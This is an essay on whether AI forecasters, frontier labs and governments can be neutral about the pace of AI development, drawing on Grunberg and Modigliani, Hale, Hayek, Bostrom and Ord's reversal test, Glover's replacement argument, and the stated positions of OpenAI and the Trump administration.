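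An AI forecast could make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. An investor who reads that AI will replace researchers in 2027 may pay for more chips, which makes that outcome more likely by then. A politician who reads the same forecast may try to prevent it. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but nobody has measured what he or anyone else did differently as a result.

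A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, but frightened governments lower that chance by 4 points for every 10 points in a published forecast. Publishing 70 percent would then reduce the true chance to 42 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent would still be right after everyone had read it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists as long as a tiny change in the forecast never makes the reaction jump.

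But there may be more than one forecast that would prove right if published. In Merton's bank example, a trusted forecaster would be right whether they predicted that the bank would fail or that it would survive. The forecaster can't choose between these predictions on accuracy alone, and the choice helps decide what happens to the customers' savings. AI forecasters could be in the same position if enough AI investors wait to see what others expect.

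Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem. If the November update frightens Congress into slowing the labs, the condition is no longer met and the forecast doesn't apply. But if the update makes investors hurry, the forecast still applies, even though its publication has influenced the outcome.

Measurements can have similar effects. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, worries that tests of how well AI can do AI research closely resemble what someone would build to speed up that research. A lab can use such a test as a warning or as a target.

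### Forecasters with something to gain

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, whose data many people on all sides of the debate rely on. In April 2025, he, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that makes training data and simulated workplaces for AI. The founders called the market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor, while others asked whether Epoch's research had been helping the labs all along.

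The founders' new jobs don't make Epoch's earlier data wrong, and anyone who doubts its figures can check many of them. The founders also deny changing sides. Besiroglu told Ngo that they hadn't belonged to the AI safety community, and Tao Lin, who had talked to the three over several years, said they had never seemed opposed to faster AI. If they're right, some readers saw careful, neutral-looking charts and wrongly assumed that the people who made them shared their worries.

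The founders' forecasts are hard to guess from their business. Besiroglu and Erdil didn't expect AI that can do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045, although one might expect a company that sells automation tools to tell investors that automation is close. Mowshowitz, who thinks this is far too late, points out that the late date helps to justify the company. Automating office work sooner mostly makes people richer if superintelligence is decades away, but it leaves less time to prepare if superintelligence is near.

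The AI Futures Project has the opposite interest. An early date makes its policy proposals look more urgent, so its forecasts deserve extra scrutiny. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, and in August it proposed rules for American labs. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to the group's blog. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the policy work delayed the forecasting.

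The group holds up fairly well against the charge that it favors early dates. It has moved its dates later as well as earlier. In August, its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now believes it is. People who only wanted alarming numbers would be unlikely to have published that estimate. In November, the group published results from several methods, with dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and admitted that its model had failed. This doesn't prove that the group doesn't lean early, but it gives critics evidence to examine.

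### Bostrom's disclaimer

Moral assumptions can get lost in the same way as conditions about policy. Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence compares the launch to risky surgery and counts only the interests of people alive today. He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's explanation of its narrow focus "a kind of deniability clause". He expects people to use the paper to argue for rushing ahead, and Bostrom to answer critics by saying he was only exploring one point of view. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that counts future generations for later.

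In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom has said that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, and that his earlier papers did the same for future generations. He conceded that people would plausibly quote the new paper carelessly. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) soon came close to doing so when it introduced the paper as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration toward superintelligence".

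The disclaimer is logically sound, because someone who also cares about future generations can accept every calculation and still want to wait. But Bostrom weakened it by stating the surgery comparison without adding "if only people alive today count", and by ending with a slogan that sounds like advice. Häggström is also right that Bostrom chose what to calculate first, a choice Weber would have allowed but wouldn't have called neutral.

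### What a forecaster can promise

A forecaster can predict what the market will do without trying to bring about any particular future, but can't promise that the forecast won't make some outcome more likely once people read it. Keeping quiet wouldn't guarantee neutrality either, since people would then act on worse information. But readers can't see a forecaster's aims, and groups that also propose laws or sell automation plainly favor some outcomes.

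Such groups can still use methods that would give the same answer to someone who wanted the opposite, which is close to what Weber asked for. For outsiders to check this, forecasters have to publish their data and the full range of dates, and say which existing policies the baseline includes and how likely the forecast's condition is to hold. They should also disclose who pays them, what they are lobbying for and what an employer won't let them say. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a test that mathematicians had helped it write. If a forecast depends on nobody slowing down, forecasters should say so in the headline.

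## Can a government or a company be neutral about the pace?

Unlike forecasters, who only describe the pace of AI development, labs and governments help to set it. Some of them still say the choice isn't theirs to make, which could mean at least four different things.

- They have no preference about whether AI comes sooner or later.
- Their aim is neutral. They may have a preference, but they don't act in order to bring it about.
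- Their effect is neutral. AI comes no sooner and no later because of what they do.
- They leave the decision to a fair procedure and abide by the result.

A soccer referee may want the home team to win and still call every foul by the rules. If a correctly awarded penalty then decides the match, the call helps one team win even though the referee aimed to be neutral.

Political philosophers distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects when debating whether a state should favor some ways of life over others. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz took neutrality to mean helping or hindering the sides equally. Will Kymlicka replied in 1989 that liberals such as John Rawls had never wanted this kind of neutrality. In a free society, some ways of life attract few followers and die out, and a liberal state lets them. Kymlicka called Raz's version consequential neutrality and the version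 he attributed to liberals justificatory neutrality, which lets a policy affect ways of life unequally as long as the state doesn't defend the policy by ranking them.

### Which kinds of neutrality are possible?

A person can be neutral about the pace of AI development, but hardly anyone who works on AI is. A company that promises investors fast growth cares how soon its next model is ready. Even someone who would accept any pace that competition produced has a preference about how the pace is chosen.

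Neutral aims are much more common than neutral effects. Members of Congress could have voted for the 2025 tax deduction for equipment without thinking about AI, even though it makes chips cheaper. But a neutral aim is a weaker excuse once the effects are known. A factory owner who doesn't aim to pollute the river is still responsible for the pollution.

Neutral effects are the hardest to achieve. Raz's idea of equal help makes some sense when two sides are competing, but "faster" and "slower" are opposite directions on a single scale, so helping both equally means leaving the pace unchanged. A chipmaker that sells to every lab on the same terms is neutral between the labs, but it still speeds up AI. A government could try to cancel out its own influence, for example by combining a subsidy that brings AI forward two months with an audit that delays it by two, but it would still have to say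 what the pace would have been without either.

A company can leave the decision to a fair procedure and still care about the outcome, just as a company in a lawsuit can want to win and sincerely accept the court's authority. But some pace has to apply while the decision is being made. If a legislature needs three years to decide how fast AI should go and the labs need two to build it, the labs will have set the pace before the legislature does. Legislators also can't be neutral in this way, because the decision is theirs to make.

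### Laws that make the market

Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that no government can avoid intervening in the economy. His argument would apply to a government that leaves the pace of AI development to the market. He was criticizing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the state to keep order and enforce contracts but, with a few exceptions, not to direct industry.

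Hale argued that a government protects property by forcing everyone except the owner to leave it alone, even those who would have used it peacefully. Someone who wants a bag of peanuts has to pay the owner five cents to lift that ban. Someone with no money may not eat anybody's food, farm anybody's land or use anybody's machines, and so has to work on an employer's terms. Workers and customers can push back by withholding their labor and their cash. Each person's income therefore depends on how much pressure they can apply, and much of that pressure comes from the law. Hale concluded that statesmen "cannot avoid interfering with economic matters".

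The market for AI depends on many laws. Trade-secret law forbids an engineer who leaves OpenAI to take its training methods to a rival. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can easily change labs and take their general know-how with them. Liability law determines who pays when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. Changing any of these rules could change the pace of AI development, and removing one would leave a different rule in its place.

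*Are Markets Coercive?*, an article in a libertarian newsletter, complains that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both use Hale's argument to condemn capitalism. Hale's essay partly supports the complaint, because he insisted that calling an act coercive doesn't condemn it. Similarly, the AI market's pace isn't too fast just because laws shape that market, though their influence does mean that a government can't escape responsibility for the pace by attributing it to the market.

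A libertarian could also object to Hale's use of "coercion." An article from the Mises Institute criticizes Hayek for counting even nagging as coercion, and argues for limiting the term to something much closer to physical violence. But police may use violence to remove a trespasser who has used none. A libertarian could reply that trespassing is aggression because the owner has a right to the land, but people would first have to agree on who should have which rights, which is what they were arguing about.

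Cass Sunstein brought this reasoning into constitutional law with his article "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Critics usually accuse the justices of overruling elected lawmakers, but Sunstein thought their main error was to treat existing property and contract law as part of nature. On that view, limiting hours seemed like government interference, but enforcing a contract for longer hours did not. Big Think describes him as denying that "status quo neutrality" exists.

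Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, disputes this account of what the justices believed. In 1917 the Court upheld workers' compensation, which replaced the common-law rules on workplace accidents. That is hard to explain if the justices considered those rules untouchable. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, concedes that his article "was not a work of legal history" but finds Bernstein's picture incomplete. The dispute matters less for AI than for legal history, because a baseline can be a human choice whether or not judges in 1905 knew it.

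### Hayek's answer

Even Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that every state must act and that everything it does interferes with something. He judged state action by whether people could foresee it. He compared good laws to the rules of the road and bad ones to orders telling drivers where to go. Laws of property and contract apply to everyone, and the people who write them can't know who will gain. On this view, the market pace isn't natural, but it is still a principled baseline because it results from general rules rather than from officials picking winners.

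This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all government action is equally an intervention. Enforcing every company's contracts is different from giving one company federal land for a data center. But different sets of general rules can produce different paces. A legislature might make labs pay for all the harm their models cause, or only for harm caused by the labs' carelessness. Both rules are general, but labs would probably move more slowly under the first.

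Hayek also accepted limits on working hours and on the use of poisonous substances, provided they applied to everyone. A 90-day wait before any new frontier model could be used for AI research would come close to meeting his standard, though there are so few frontier labs that lawmakers would know exactly which ones they were slowing down. A power to block individual models would be harder to defend. Hayek's principle can help a government decide what form a limit should take, but not how fast AI should develop.

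### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. A government could use this distinction to argue that if a lab causes a catastrophe, the government merely allowed it.

Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule rejected that defense in a 2005 article on capital punishment. They argued that governments always have to choose between policies, and that permitting private killings is as much a choice as forbidding them. Carol Steiker replied that a state itself kills the prisoners it executes but doesn't commit the murders it fails to prevent. Her reply seems right about blame, but it doesn't help a government that wants to have no effect, because people still die in murders that the police could have stopped.

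Hale had already noticed that the distinction between acting and failing to act is hard to draw. A driver does nothing illegal by starting a car. The legal wrong is the failure to stop it in time, though saying that the driver "ran over" someone makes it sound like an act. Whoever sets a dangerous thing in motion has a duty to stop it. A lab that trains a powerful model is in the driver's position, and a government that rushed the permits for the lab's data center is less of a bystander than one that didn't.

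The distinction between doing harm and allowing it also counts against slowing down. Blocking a rescuer is usually worse than failing to rescue someone, so a government that delays AI, and with it new medicines, does more than allow people to die. Supporters of a limit would answer that this rescuer is endangering others, like someone driving an ambulance down a crowded sidewalk. Whether to stop the ambulance depends on how many people are on the sidewalk and how sick the patient is, so the government still has to weigh the consequences.

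### The reversal test

Some people oppose both a limit on AI labs and a crash program to speed them up. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check such views for status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 percent wanted to pay more for the reliable service. Bostrom and Ord think emotional attachment is unlikely to explain why most people in each group favored the service they already had.

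Under the test, anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad has to consider whether lowering it would be bad too. If it would, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most points on a curve aren't peaks, so the present level would be the best one only through luck or some process that pushes the quantity toward its best value.

Evolution tends to keep the human heart close to its best size. Prices do something similar for the supply of bread, since a baker who makes too much or too little loses money. But a frontier lab receives only part of the benefit it creates and bears only part of the risk, and nothing ensures that the effects of these two gaps on its pace cancel out. Anyone who thinks the current pace of AI development is the best one needs another explanation for why it would be.

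Bostrom and Ord admit that the reversal test is less decisive about very large changes, so a person can oppose both a thirty-year ban and a wartime crash program without having to explain much. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think, and that they overlooked one way to meet the burden of proof.

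The test also misses people who care about how the pace is set rather than the pace itself. Bostrom and Ord's extended version helps identify them. In it, poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence, doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment, and years later the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would add new poison to keep intelligence from rising. In an AI version, a memory shortage slows the labs by 20 percent. Defenders of the market pace probably wouldn't ask the government to make up the difference, and when the shortage ended they wouldn't ask for a limit to preserve the slower pace. They want the government to stay out whatever the pace, and they have to defend that as a view about procedure.

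### Ignorance, the cost of change and distrust

A government or company could argue that nobody knows whether a faster or slower pace would be better. Bostrom and Ord, replying to a similar argument, say that uncertainty favors leaving things alone only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. Not knowing which direction is better is a reason to gather better evidence and to prefer changes that a government can reverse, but it is not evidence that the present pace is right.

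Change also has costs. The United States might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch, because switching would be expensive. In the case of human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord answer that people would bear the cost once and benefit permanently. That answer is less convincing for AI, because a limit might last only a few years, leaving little time for its benefits to make up for the cost of new agencies, audits and lost investment. It becomes convincing again if the limit prevents a permanent catastrophe.

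The best argument for leaving the pace to the market is distrust of whoever would otherwise set it, because this argument doesn't require the market pace to be right. It depends on whether officials would make larger errors than the market. In a made-up example, harm grows with the square of the error, and the market is 30 percent too fast. Officials who are right on average but typically miss by 40 percent would do more harm than the market, since 40² is 1,600 and 30² is 900. If they typically missed by 20 percent, they would do less than half as much harm as the market.

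This reply rests on a judgment about whose errors are larger. It also applies to officials who want to speed AI up, so a person who doesn't trust the government to choose a pace should object to AI subsidies as well as AI limits.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Companies often say their choice makes no difference because a competitor would build the same thing. Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, considers a scientist who uses this excuse to take a job developing chemical weapons. Glover observes that it would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody else can always be found to do the job. He still takes the excuse seriously because he thinks the consequences of an act are what matter, and they may not change if somebody else really would do exactly the same thing.

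Glover first responds to people who say that their contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. He concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which no single act seems to change the outcome. He argues that each act usually has some chance of being the one that changes it, and that this chance has to count.

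Replacement is a different matter, because a bandit who stayed home might send a cousin. How much one lab changes the date therefore depends on where its people and chips would otherwise go. Take three equal labs that would together reach some milestone in 24 months. One of them closes, and a share *f* of its resources goes to the other two. If progress is proportional to total effort, the delay in months is

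24(1 − *f*)/(2 + *f*)

Labs duplicate much of one another's work, so doubling effort probably less than doubles the speed of progress. In the last column of the table, speed is assumed to grow with the square root of effort.

| Share of the lab's resources that rivals take over | Delay if speed is proportional to effort | Delay if speed grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 5.4 months |
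| Half | 4.8 months | 2.3 months |
| Nine tenths | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |

By the same figures, a third lab that joins two others brings the milestone only slightly closer if it mostly hires people away from them, but can bring it months closer if it adds new money and chips. The calculation leaves out the pressure that a new competitor puts on the others to hurry.

Even 0.4 months is about 12 days, and roughly two million people die in that time at the current death rate. A lab that expects its AI to cure most fatal diseases, or one that fears a catastrophe, can't consistently treat 12 days as negligible. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, explains the mistake with famine relief. A donor who can't end a famine may still save one person, and that person's life matters just as much as it would if nobody else were hungry.

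Glover also thinks people overlook side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job on principle makes such work a little less respectable and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal can also lead to others, just as a few people selling a currency can make others lose confidence in it. He concedes that these effects may not be enough reason to refuse for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers. The head of a frontier lab, by contrast, has plenty of money and an audience.

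The fact that others are building something also doesn't make it wise to join them. AI Impacts compares AI to a "Trojan horse race", in which cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and if they hold soldiers, the city that wins the race is the first to be attacked.

A lab could answer that it is safer than whoever would replace it. That may be a good defense, but the lab is then claiming to change the outcome for the better rather than to make no difference, so people can reasonably ask for evidence.

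### Can something be inevitable and still need help?

The founders of Mechanize call full automation inevitable and run a company to bring it about. This is consistent if they mean that automation will come eventually and that sooner would be better. Karl Marx held a similar view of history, writing in the preface to *Capital* (1867) that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

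Even if automation is inevitable, a company is responsible for its effect on the date, just as a poisoner is responsible for a death even though the victim would have died eventually. If a company's work brings automation forward by a year, the company is responsible for the effects of that change, including any cures that come sooner and any safety work that nobody had time to finish. A company that made no difference to the date would avoid the blame, but it would also have no reason to tell investors or recruits that it was speeding up progress.

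### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a proposal for a federal law, argues that decisions about the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should come from democratic processes.

According to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI's three main goals include building an automated AI researcher and accelerating the economy. A company that works toward both isn't neutral about the pace of AI development in its aims or its effects. OpenAI's claim to be neutral therefore makes sense only as a promise to respect a fair procedure, just as a company can want to win a lawsuit and still obey the court.

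A court, however, can rule against the company. Under the June proposal, federal evaluators would assess the most capable models before release, but their job would be "not to approve or block deployments". Developers would publish the findings and make their own decisions, and they could release a model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks, which would take the decision away from one set of elected lawmakers. It also asks the government to invest in compute and energy, which would speed up AI development before anybody had voted on the pace.

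In OpenAI's defense, it says the evaluations are meant to give lawmakers the information they need to decide on the pace, and it wants the evaluators' role to grow over time. Congress could go further, but a law that required measuring the pace and left every lab free to set its own would not carry out the principle OpenAI began with.

OpenAI's other statements go further. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that leading developers might someday have to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI came close to improving itself. In a June 2026 post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki favored an international body able to coordinate "slowing frontier development when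 needed". OpenAI has since promised to push for global standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". A body with the power to coordinate a slowdown could rule against OpenAI, so these proposals fit the principle much better than the June evaluators do.

OpenAI still has to decide what to do until such a body exists. Altman said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Although waiting for a democratic decision is a reason not to impose one's own pace on everybody else, it doesn't justify going at full speed in the meantime. OpenAI's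 partial pause in August suggests that the company knows this.

A procedure is also less fair if one side pays for much of the campaign. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Still, voters who are told that they decide the pace might want to know who is trying to persuade them.

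### The Trump administration's position

President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19, 2026, that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Taken alone, this could be Hayek's kind of neutrality, in which the state enforces general rules and lets companies set their own pace.

The administration's own documents rule out that reading. An executive order from January 2025 made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI plan of July 2025 called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and proposed federal help with data centers, power and exports. The government therefore has a preference and an aim, and it adopted faster permits and offered federal land to advance that aim. It also limits chip sales to China, so it is deliberately trying to slow some labs while helping others.

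An administration that thinks faster is better can consistently remove rules and add support, since both speed up American AI. Common Dreams reports that American officials defend unrestrained development by arguing that any slowdown would give rivals such as China an edge. That argument is about outcomes, so people can test it against the evidence on China's progress and on the dangers of going fast.

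The administration chooses a pace for AI whenever it tries to speed it up, so it would contradict itself only if it rejected limits on the ground that governments should not choose the pace. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture comes close to this contradiction. If big companies can turn a safety law to their advantage, they can do the same with a subsidy or a fast permit, and an official who fears capture should watch those just as closely.

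The administration has a better claim than any company to be following a fair procedure, because voters elected the president and can elect a different one. But Congress and the states are also part of that procedure. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Going to court is legitimate, and the states may win. Still, an administration content to let the democratic process settle the pace would have had less reason to sue.

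To come as close as possible to Hayek's kind of neutrality, a government would end its special help for AI and any special burdens on it, apply the same tax, land and liability rules to labs as to everyone else, and let the states pass their own general laws. AI might well advance more slowly under those rules than it does now.
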